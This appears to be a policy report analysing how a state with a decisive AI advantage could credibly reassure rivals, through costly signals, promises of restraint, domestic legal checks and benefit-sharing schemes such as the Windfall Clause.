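An aggressive leader that dominates the rival gets *V* − *m* whichever signal it has sent, but its payoff for refraining depends on the signal. If it has paid a sunk cost or owes an installment cost, it loses *m* either way, so dominating still leaves it better off by *V* than refraining. If it has tied its hands or paid a reducible cost, it loses *m* only if it dominates, so dominating leaves it better off by only *V* − *m*.

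### Why an aggressive leader copies the signal

A signal reveals whether the leader is restrained or aggressive only if restrained leaders send it and aggressive ones do not (a separating equilibrium). If both types send it (a pooling equilibrium), the rival learns nothing about which type it faces.

Suppose that *V* is 50 and war costs each side 20. A restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent the war, because a larger one would exceed the loss from fighting. An aggressive leader will accept up to 70, because it avoids the loss of 20 and then gains 50. An aggressive leader will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would. The same figures apply to installment costs. This fails Kydd's condition, which requires the trustworthy side to be willing to accept a higher cost for trust than the untrustworthy side.

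A leader that spent heavily on foreign aid to prove its goodwill would thus show only that it wanted to avoid an early war, which both types want. Patell and Guest allow that such spending might help indirectly. Voters who would forgive their government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary might still resent the money it had wasted on making the promise look sincere, so breaking the promise would do the government slightly more political damage.

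The result depends on both types losing equally from war. If a restrained leader would lose 80 and an aggressive one only 20, a sunk cost between 70 and 80 would separate them, because only the restrained leader would accept it. Some governments may well dread war more than others, perhaps because they value trade with the rival or have weaker support at home. But for the signal to work, the difference in losses has to exceed the aggressive leader's whole gain from domination. This is harder to believe the larger the advantage that AI could bring.

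### Penalties that change what the leader will do

Tying hands works differently because a leader that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty. If *V* is 50, a penalty of 30 is too small. An aggressive leader would accept it, wait until it had the advantage, dominate the rival and still come out 20 ahead. With a penalty of 50, it would gain nothing by dominating, and Patell and Guest assume that it would then refrain. A slightly larger penalty would leave it worse off if it dominated. In general, the penalty *m* must be at least as large as *V*, and the same condition applies to reducible costs.

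This is a pooling equilibrium. A restrained leader accepts the penalty because it never expects to incur it, and an aggressive one accepts because refusing would provoke an attack. The rival therefore learns nothing about the leader's type. It holds back because, with the penalty in place, even an aggressive leader would choose to leave it alone. The rival can therefore rely on the penalty even if it thinks the leader is probably aggressive.

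In the model, a penalty of 30 has no more effect on an aggressive leader than no penalty, because the rival knows that *V* is exactly 50. Real governments would have only a vague idea of how much other governments value domination. If the rival thinks that *V* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a penalty of 30 would restrain three in ten aggressive leaders, and a penalty of 50 would restrain half. Modest penalties would then provide some reassurance, but complete reassurance would require a penalty of 100.

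But the leader sets the penalty before it has the advantage and decides whether to incur it afterwards, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. If AI made the leader's economy ten times larger, losing a sum that looks enormous today might hardly matter. Audience costs could shrink too. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the leader. Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would fall to zero, since a country that ruled as a tyrant would give up the chance to prosper with a good reputation, but they don't think what remained would be enough.

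Reducible costs avoid some of these difficulties because they involve concrete assets and do not depend on voters' anger. But if the leader has put up 50 and the rival attacks anyway, the leader loses 70 instead of 20, a risk that tying hands does not carry. Before putting up anything, even a restrained leader would therefore want to know that the rival would accept the arrangement.

### When the two types do separate

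Patell and Guest describe one case in which tying hands or a reducible cost reveals the leader's type. An aggressive leader may fear that if it leaves its advantage unused, the rival will build its own powerful AI and catch up. Let *r* be the aggressive leader's loss from this prospect. The types separate if *r* is at least *c* and *m* is at least *V* + *c*.

With the same figures as before, the penalty has to be at least 70 and the fear of being overtaken has to count for at least 20. Suppose they are 75 and 25. An aggressive leader that accepted the penalty would end up at −25 whether or not it kept its promise. A war now would leave it at −20, so it refuses the penalty and fights. A restrained leader accepts the penalty and gets zero.

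In this case the rival does learn whether the leader is aggressive, but if it is, the result is war. A milder fear of being overtaken also makes peace harder to secure, by raising the penalty required. If *r* is only 10, both types accept the penalty, but an aggressive leader now loses 10 by keeping the promise, so the penalty must be at least 60 to stop it from dominating the rival. Even with this fear added, sunk and installment costs do not separate the types, because any cost large enough to deter an aggressive leader would also deter a restrained one.

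### When the leader's intentions change

The leader's type, treated as fixed so far, can change when an election replaces the government or the people in office change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and it may get worse as the advantage approaches. No official has ever held such power, so a rival has no record to predict how anyone would behave with it, and may suspect that the power itself will corrupt whoever holds it.

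Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor of Germany, spent years building a reputation for restraint. As Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) recount in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, he declined to annex Austrian territory after defeating Austria and bound Germany to a series of treaties. This helped delay an alliance between France and Russia, but his successors undermined his work. In 2003, the Libyan ruler Muammar al-Gadhafi dismantled his nuclear programme after repeated assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. Eight years later, under a different president, the United States intervened militarily against his government.

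Patell and Guest add this problem to their model by supposing that a restrained leader may turn aggressive before it gets the advantage, with probability *p*. The rival then expects to lose *p* × *V_B* by waiting and *c* by attacking, so it holds back only if *p* is at most *c*/*V_B*. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, the limit is 0.2. It would then attack if it saw more than a one in five chance of the leader turning aggressive, even if it had perfect proof that the leader is restrained now.

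The limit applies to the whole period of the leader's advantage, which could span several governments. If each new government had an 8 per cent chance of being aggressive, there would be about a 22 per cent chance that at least one of the next three was aggressive, which already exceeds the limit.

The formula assumes that a leading power that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage despite the penalty. But if the penalty is large enough to restrain any future government, and stays in place when intentions change, those changes no longer matter. This is another reason to prefer penalties to evidence of goodwill. Assets held by a third party remain at risk under a new government, whereas evidence about current officials loses value when they leave.

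### A rival that is unsure

Patell and Guest's formal model also assumes that the leader will get a decisive advantage and that an attack would prevent it. They argue, without modeling it, that doubts about the advantage make reassurance easier. This report adds two probabilities to their rule to show by how much. Let *d* be the chance that the leader will obtain a decisive advantage if nobody attacks, and *w* the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let *p* now stand for the overall chance that the leader would exploit the advantage, whether it is already aggressive or becomes so.

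If the rival waits, it expects to lose *d* × *p* × *V_B*. If it attacks, it pays *c*, and with probability 1 − *w* the attack fails and it faces the same expected loss as before. The rival therefore does at least as well by waiting if

*d* × *p* × *w* × *V_B* ≤ *c*.

With *c* at 20 and *V_B* at 100, the rival's tolerance for a leader that might be aggressive varies widely with the other two probabilities:

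| Chance that the advantage is real (*d*) | Chance that an attack prevents it (*w*) | Highest *p* at which the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 30% | 60% | 100% |

Suppose the rival initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader would abuse its power. If it is sure about everything else, reassurance has to reduce that to 20 per cent. If it also sees only a 50 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, a reduction to 40 per cent is enough. In the last two rows, it would wait without any reassurance. A leader might therefore do enough to satisfy a rival with such doubts, even if it could never prove its restraint to a frightened rival without them.

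The formula probably overstates the appeal of attacking, because it assumes that a failed attack leaves the leader's intentions unchanged. A leader that survived an attack might be much more inclined to dominate the attacker.

Covert sabotage takes more reassurance to prevent because the rival loses little by trying it. Suppose the rival loses only 2 by one such act, which has a 10 per cent chance of stopping the advantage, and the advantage has a 50 per cent chance of being real. The rival then holds back only if *p* is at most 40 per cent. If it puts *p* at 50 per cent, it would not bomb a data centre on the terms in the third row of the table, but it would try to corrupt a training run.

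Uncertainty can also disappear. If the rival's estimate of *d* rose from 30 to 90 per cent as AI improved, with *w* still at 60 per cent, the highest tolerable *p* would fall from 100 to 37 per cent. A leader that waits for signs of alarm before offering anything may then have to find stronger commitments in a hurry. Patell and Guest similarly argue that, in diplomacy, a leader may discover too late that its assurances have failed to convince.

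A promise of restraint can make the rival surer of the leader's advantage. Patell and Guest warn that if the United States rewrote its rules on autonomous or secret weapons to reassure other countries, they might conclude that it expected AI to produce new weapons soon. Suppose such a step lowered *p* from 50 to 40 per cent but raised *d* from 40 to 60 per cent, and that an attack would certainly work. The expected loss from waiting would rise from 20, the most the rival will tolerate, to 24. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because a change in weapons rules is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is near. The risk should be smaller still if the promise covers all countries' AI, or if a government makes it before anyone thinks that government is close to a breakthrough.

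### What survey experiments add

None of these models shows whether people believe a powerful state's assurances. Cebul and his co-authors tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Each participant read about an imaginary crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader threatened "active measures" if Washington refused and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had shown restraint after a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020.

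Chinese military superiority made the threat more credible but the assurance less so, lowering the assurance's credibility by 0.18 points on a five-point scale in the simplest of the statistical models that Cebul and colleagues report. In the same model, a record of restraint raised it by 0.34 points. Respondents were also more willing to accept China's demand when they believed both its threat and its assurance.

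The finding about power supports the theory's central claim that strength makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* identifies a similar "assurance dilemma", in which a state undermines its assurances by making its threats more credible and severe. An AI leader that displayed new weapons to deter sabotage would face this dilemma.

The finding about reputation is more encouraging, but it applies less well to a state with a decisive advantage. Cebul and colleagues describe two ways in which a record of restraint could help. It may show that the state has limited aims, or it may give the state a reputation that it wants to keep for later disputes. Only the second can help with a commitment problem, and only if the reputation is worth more to the state than what it could gain by breaking its word. China in the experiment would need other countries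 to believe it again, but a state with a decisive advantage might not.

Patell and Guest also cite a later survey experiment as evidence that reputation can support assurances. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan would announce a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This was a cleaner test of a broken promise than the one about the islands, because the behaviour was the same for both groups and only the earlier commitment differed. In the islands test, China both broke its word to Vietnam and behaved more aggressively.

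Learning of the broken commitment lowered respondents' belief in China's future promises by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who thought they would probably believe China fell by 18 percentage points, while the 5-point fall for Japan was not statistically significant. But respondents were not significantly less willing to cooperate with either government, which suggests that a state can lose credibility without losing much cooperation.

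Quek's experiments instead address whether the kind of cost matters to people judging a signal. He told 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each respondent read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated the threat's credibility from 0 to 6. Reducible costs raised the average rating from 3.1 with no cost to 4.0 with a low cost and 5.0 with a high one. For sunk costs, the ratings were 3.4, 3.0 and 4.3, so only the high cost raised credibility. Tying hands followed the same pattern, while the results for installment costs were weaker.

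These were threats, so the finding that sunk costs were credible does not contradict Patell and Guest. A state that cares little about a territory has less reason to waste money pretending that it does, whereas an aggressive AI leader has more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war. But respondents may also have been impressed by sacrifice in general, without asking who else would have made it. If foreign officials reason in the same way, an AI leader's sunk costs could reassure them more than the model predicts. The leader would be unwise to count on this with a government whose analysts have good reason to look for deception.

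All three studies surveyed members of the American public about hypothetical disputes, and the first two mostly tested how they judged China. Reassurance over AI would require Chinese officials to judge the United States, with their country's independence at stake instead of a few islands. Cebul and his co-authors expect officials and the public to react in the same direction, though perhaps not equally strongly, and they found similar results among respondents who more closely resembled policymakers. That gives some reason to trust the direction of the effects, but the size of an effect in a survey is weak evidence of whether a government would risk a war.

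The weaker reaction to Japan raises another doubt about audience costs. If people generally forgive allies more readily than rivals, a leading power that broke its promise would lose the most credibility with countries that already distrusted it. Its allies, whose trade and military help it would miss most, might penalize it least.

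## Promises not to use the advantage

A leader that wants to calm a rival quickly can start by making promises. It could promise not to attack the rival's AI projects, or never to strike first with weapons developed using AI. It could also promise to respect the rival's survival and sovereignty, however powerful the leader becomes.

### Leaving the rival's AI projects alone

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress in AI. The United States would adopt this as official doctrine, be open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone. He doesn't expect the pledges to remove every fear, because the two governments trust each other too little. He sees them as a baseline for further measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological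 weapons. The United States would also disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure so that it didn't have to rely on China's word.

If the leader and its rival both promise not to sabotage each other, the rival gives up more. Sabotage may be its only way to stop the leader, while a leader that is comfortably ahead has little need for it. In return, the rival gets a chance to catch up without interference.

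The leader would find its side of the bargain hardest to keep once the rival began to recover. In the worked example, suppose the leader now has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, but the odds will be even again from the next period on. Attacking now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.5, or 9, to the leader. If it keeps its word, it can take the whole prize today, but from the next period it will have to leave the rival 4.5 of the remaining 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5, or 5.95. Because its power is about to decline, the leader has a motive for preventive war, and a pledge it made when it felt safe would have to outweigh a gain of about 3.

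Neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping this promise. A sabotaged training run can look like one that failed on its own, so a state might miss a real breach or retaliate for one that never happened.

### Strikes, survival and sovereignty

Patell and Guest define a first strike as a pre-emptive attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. A promise never to launch one would protect the rival's ability to hit back. But a leader that could disarm its rival might never need to strike, because it could make demands under the implied threat of an attack. Only a promise to respect the rival's survival and sovereignty covers such coercion.

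The United States has already made this broader promise in general terms, in the United Nations Charter and in its 1972 Shanghai Communiqué with China. Repeating it for AI would at least confirm that it applies to new kinds of power, but would not settle what the words mean. Chinese officials would take a promise to respect their country's sovereignty to cover Taiwan, but American officials would not.

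The promise would also leave the leader free to bargain hard over everything else, such as trade, but that may not matter. In the worked example, a guaranteed share of about 0.39 of the prize was enough to prevent war. A promise to respect the rival's survival and self-government would therefore be enough if the rival believed it and if these made up at least two-fifths of what it has at stake. Most governments probably value their survival much more highly than that.

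Some Americans would object to conceding anything to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be acting in its own interest, since a preventive war with a near-equal would do the country great harm even if it won. In their view, it would give up only the ability to destroy other states, so the objection succeeds only if the United States values that ability more than avoiding such a war. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

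This answers the objection to a narrow promise. But Patell and Guest also warn that once adversaries know the United States can bind itself, they may press it to accept less reasonable commitments. A rival that could sabotage data centres would have some leverage to do this. The United States could limit the risk by promising only to respect sovereignty and asking China to promise the same.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *AI and Grand Strategy* in January 2026. In it, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen make the case for restraint in the older sense used in American foreign policy, a grand strategy with fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the domestic economy. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure, so China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat. In their view, a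 gap in AI would matter only if it became large enough to endanger the American homeland. They would therefore rely less on punitive trade restrictions and more on partnerships that secure chips and minerals.

This strategy does not commit the United States to any limit on how it would use a decisive advantage. China might find an America with fewer overseas commitments less threatening, and would welcome easier trade. But Lonergan and Jensen also want the United States to strive for the lead in AI and regulate its companies less, and they expect drones to replace some of its soldiers. A rival could find parts of this programme alarming, because a country that risks fewer of its own people in a war may be quicker to start one.

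### Checks at home

A public promise constrains a government only if breaking it would hurt that government. Patell and Guest look for ways American law could make breaking one more damaging, mostly by ensuring that more people hear about an attack beforehand and have a chance to object.

Article I of the Constitution requires Congress to approve a war, but presidents have often used limited force on their own authority under Article II. The War Powers Resolution then requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves. Successive administrations have found ways around these rules. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. In 2018 government lawyers argued that strikes in Syria fell short of war in the constitutional sense. In 2025 the Trump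 administration argued that it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites, partly because it was helping to defend another country. A leader could also justify an AI-enabled attack as the defence of an ally.

Proposed war powers laws might also fail to cover an AI-enabled first strike. For example, the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014 would have covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A cyberattack or an attack by a swarm of autonomous weapons might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Patell and Guest suggest a narrow law that would require consultation before any use of force against a foreign state. To cover such attacks, that law would have to define force by its effect on the target, regardless of how long the attack lasts or who carries it out. Congress has enacted none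 of the three recent reform bills they discuss, and a law giving it a firm veto would be even harder to pass.

A president could also avoid a public debate by acting covertly. The law normally requires the president to tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action within 48 hours of approving it and before it begins. But in "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, and can continue to withhold the information from the rest of the committees after 180 days by declaring that those circumstances persist. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest point out that these exceptions could leave most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They propose setting a fixed deadline, abolishing the 180-day extension, and also notifying the armed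 services and foreign affairs committees when a covert action amounts to a use of force.

The weapons themselves might be secret. The Department of Defense protects its most sensitive technology in Special Access Programs, and the defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting for some of these programs, so that only the heads of the relevant congressional committees and a few of their staff hear the details. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI and declaring that the United States would use these weapons only in response to aggression. The Pentagon official in charge of policy, who helps oversee the programs, could also explain the rules to foreign governments.

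The earlier worry about alarming the rival is serious here, because special rules for secret AI weapons might suggest that such weapons are on the way. But the second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, which Lonergan and Jensen quote, already claims publicly that AI "will decide the future of military power". A rival that takes this claim seriously would learn little more from a promise not to abuse that power. The rules would reveal more if they named particular weapons, so the government should write them in general terms.

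Presidents can make some changes without Congress. They could adopt a no-first-strike policy in a national security memorandum or in the armed forces' rules of engagement, though a successor could cancel either one. They could also appoint military and political leaders with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest think such appointments would be weak evidence on their own, partly because foreign governments may not notice the appointees' records.

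All these checks depend on somebody objecting. If most of Congress wanted to exploit the advantage, telling its members in advance would restrain no one. And if a strike took an hour, any political punishment would come after the rival had lost. The checks would help most against a small group in the executive branch acting alone, because dozens of informed legislators could protest, leak the plan or cut off money for any further action.

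### How rivals have judged earlier promises

Nuclear powers have made comparable promises for decades. Chambers, Milne and colleagues describe a no-first-use policy in *No-First Use of Nuclear Weapons* as a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. China made this pledge on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964 and has repeated it unconditionally ever since. The promise did not reveal a new capability, because the world already knew about the bomb.

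The Soviet Union followed in June 1982, when Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told a special UN session on disarmament that Leonid Brezhnev had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Moscow had said the same before, but The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982) noted that this was its first public vow in an international forum. Russia abandoned the pledge in 1993, after its conventional forces had declined. The Los Angeles Times editorial *New Hot Air After Old?* dismissed Brezhnev's promise as "no more than hot air to begin with".

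The Soviet promise may have been sincere. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former head of the Soviet general staff, told American researchers that his country never intended to use nuclear weapons first, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified American documents. He had an obvious reason to say so even if it was false. But if he was telling the truth, the Soviet Union meant its promise and still failed to convince its opponents.

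Talmadge, Michelini and Narang (2024), in *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared reactions to the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. They found that adversaries believe such a pledge only when relations are already fairly good, or when the state's armed forces could not strike them first anyway. A leading AI power with a decisive advantage over a hostile rival would meet neither condition, because relations would be bad and its advantage would be the ability to strike.

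Of these promises, the one never to strike first with AI-derived weapons is most like a nuclear no-first-use pledge, but the comparison is imperfect. A state that broke a nuclear pledge against another nuclear power would risk devastating retaliation, so the pledge was never the main reason for restraint. A decisive AI advantage would remove much of that risk, and restraint would depend more on the promise itself. No state has broken a no-first-use pledge, but this does not show how firm the pledges are, because none of the states that made them has faced defeat in a major war while its pledge was in force.

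The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 is a better parallel for a promise about sovereignty. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state, and by 1996 it had sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

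The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. It called for consultations and, if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression or threats, an appeal to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Western governments imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for breaking its promise, but the prospect of sanctions had not deterred it.

Ukraine's position differed from China's in that Ukraine gave up weapons it had never been able to launch independently, whereas China would keep a nuclear force under its own control. But China would be in a similar position if it abandoned its advanced AI project in return for a promise, or merely waited until it was too late to sabotage the American one. Like Ukraine, it would lose something it could not easily recover, while the stronger state could change its mind at any time.

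A promise can fail even if no one planned to break it, as happened in Libya. Gadhafi disarmed in 2003 with American assurances against regime change. In 2011 he used force against an uprising, and the UN Security Council authorised action to protect civilians. The United States and its allies then bombed his forces until rebels captured and killed him. The Obama administration said the strikes were not hostilities, so the domestic check on breaking the promise failed too. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to invade.

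A leading AI power could likewise promise honestly and later decide it had an overwhelming reason to act, such as a massacre or an imminent attack on an ally. Libya was far weaker than China, and the intervention there began with a revolt, which might never happen under an AI agreement. Even so, a rival would want to know whether the promise allowed exceptions and who would decide when one applied.

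Promises of restraint are sometimes kept, though the broken ones are easier to remember. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy gave a conditional assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba, and it did not invade for the rest of the Cold War, despite its enormous military superiority. But the Soviet Union protected Cuba and could retaliate elsewhere, and a state facing a rival with a decisive advantage would have no such protector.

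### Who can speak for the leader

Only a government can promise not to go to war, but in the United States private companies build the most advanced AI. These companies could promise not to develop certain capabilities, or to withhold them from the armed forces. The experience of Anthropic, one such company, suggests what might happen to these promises under competition.

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy committing it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when its competitors have strong safety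 measures that it has yet to match. The second is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This second promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that Anthropic's original pledge was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but the second version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund prefer an honest revision to a promise the company would not have kept, and they stress that the revision left Anthropic's existing protections in place. Zvi Mowshowitz, however, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy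 v3* that many close observers considered the commitment broken, and that some now regard all such promises as worthless.

Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation it was worried about had arisen, because it expected that keeping the promise would put it at a disadvantage. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A state could use the same argument to justify abandoning a promise not to build a particular weapon or model. The argument would be weaker against a promise not to attack anyone, since a leader does not fall behind by leaving its rivals alone.

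Under the revised policy, Anthropic promises to be most cautious when it is well ahead and less cautious when others are close. Rival governments, by contrast, expect a leading state to behave worst when it is furthest ahead.

Two of Anthropic's difficulties would recur in a promise between governments. Anthropic (2026) says its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. It also had a reason not to declare that it had reached one, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A state that promised special restraint once it had a decisive advantage would have a similar reason never to admit that it had one.

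A company can also change its promises quickly. Anthropic's board can revise the policy after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and no foreign government has a say. An American law could bind every company at once, and a treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Either would be harder to abandon than a company policy, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from the one limiting missile defences.

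The American government has recently offered some reassurance while also declaring that it wants to dominate AI. In January 2025 an executive order made it official policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in the field. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the talks should prevent misunderstandings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each side can use such talks to negotiate promises and explain frightening events, but the talks do not limit what either may do with an advantage.

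Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went a little further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed people should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency reported a vaguer call by Xi to keep AI under human control. If both governments honour this understanding, it should reduce the danger of a war that no one ordered, and it would leave an official answerable for any attack. But a president who personally ordered a first strike would not break it. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which would help preserve the lead that makes a promise necessary.

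## Sharing the benefits and committing windfall profits

A rival that doubts the leader's promises may prefer money, technology or a stake in the leader's AI companies. The leader could offer these so that the rival also gains when the leader pulls ahead. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) calls this benefit sharing, which it defines as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits.

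Most work on sharing AI's benefits concerns poorer countries. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, for example, worry that billions of people there will miss out. But Dennis and colleagues also consider sharing with a competitor. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer competing states limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A state that could count on such benefits would lose less by coming second, so it might cut back its own project rather than risk a race. They expect this kind of sharing to be politically harder and more dangerous than sharing with poor countries.

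### What the leader could share

An offer's value to a rival depends on when the rival receives the benefit, whether the leader can take it back, and how much stronger it makes the rival.

| What the leader shares | When the rival receives it | Can the leader take it back? | How much power it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | At once, or as profits arrive | Not after payment, but it can stop later payments | Little directly, though money buys chips and weapons |
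| Access to AI services | While the service runs | Yes, within minutes | Little, and the rival may come to depend on it |
| Computing hardware | On delivery | Hardly, but it can withhold repairs and newer chips | Much, if the rival has the engineers and data to use it |
| Model weights | On delivery | No | Much at first, less as better models appear |
| Ownership stakes | On transfer, with income later | Yes, if its government freezes or seizes them | Little, unless they carry votes or access to technology |

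Access over the internet is the safest option for the leader, because it can watch how the rival uses a model and end the access at will. For the same reason, it offers the rival little reassurance. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country which builds its economy and public services around a foreign model becomes easier to threaten. Renting out computing power through the cloud has the same weakness. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main AI services in China.

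Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system, and once the leader shares the weights, it cannot take them back. The leader could limit the danger by sharing an older model or one built only for medicine, but China already makes strong models and would gain little from these. Chips are more valuable to a rival like China than to a poor country, because using them takes skilled engineers, data and electricity, all of which China has.

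The United States might share AI that mainly helps a country protect itself, such as tools that detect epidemics or find flaws in software. It already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space, despite the distrust between them. A tool that finds software flaws could make a rival's infrastructure harder to attack, which addresses its fear more directly than money would. But the same tool can also help an attacker, and a suspicious government might hesitate to run American software on its most sensitive networks.

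If a rival owned shares in the leader's AI companies, it would gain from their success. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* explores letting investors worldwide own shares in the companies that develop AGI, but concedes that very rapid AI improvement would put any such structure under great strain. Foreign shareholders also depend on the law of the company's home country. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had provoked the freeze, but a Chinese government offered shares in an American company would remember how quickly it happened.

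### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) contains the most detailed plan for sharing money, which a longer report developed further (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). An AI company would promise to give away a rising share of any profits above a set fraction of the world's output, and would make that promise before it had a serious prospect of earning that much. The plan mainly responds to inequality and unemployment, but O'Keefe and colleagues hope that spreading the money across borders would also make countries less hostile in competing for AI's benefits.

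Their illustrative schedule works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit.

| Band of annual profit, as a share of world output | Share of that band the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 per cent of the next $2,412 billion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2,320 billion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit.

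That donation is enormous, but any one rival's share of it would be small. If the company divided it equally among the world's people, and China still had about a sixth of them, China would receive roughly $81 billion a year, or 0.03 per cent of world output. Even a company that captured the world's entire output would give away only about 47 per cent of it, split among everyone.

The promise costs the company little when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that it has a 1 per cent chance of reaching $5 trillion in profit by 2060, after which it would pay $488.12 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10 per cent a year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the cash donations of the most generous American company in 2015. This estimate is too low, because they seem to have multiplied by 0.9 for each of the 41 years instead of dividing by 1.1,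 the usual method. Dividing gives about $980 million, more than twice those donations but still affordable for a large technology company.

The clause's low expected cost helps make it legal. American managers must act in their company's interests, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts would judge the promise by its expected cost at signing. The researchers compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time but later earned him more than $5 billion.

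But a promise that costs little to sign is weak evidence of generosity, because a company that expected to escape it later would sign too. The promise also wouldn't restrain the leader's government, because the company owes the payments whether or not its government dominates the rival. In Patell and Guest's model, these payments are installment costs.

### Who could enforce it

A company this profitable would have a strong reason to try to escape the clause. In a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike notes that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to avoid the clause for a single year. His figures imply a clause that takes nearly all of the company's profit. But under the schedule above, with world output at $268 trillion, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still far more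 than any lawsuit has ever cost.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) is more hopeful. In its model, companies competing to build transformative AI often gain by joining a windfall clause and rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their competitors are. But the model covers companies that are still competing, and Leike is worried about one that has already won.

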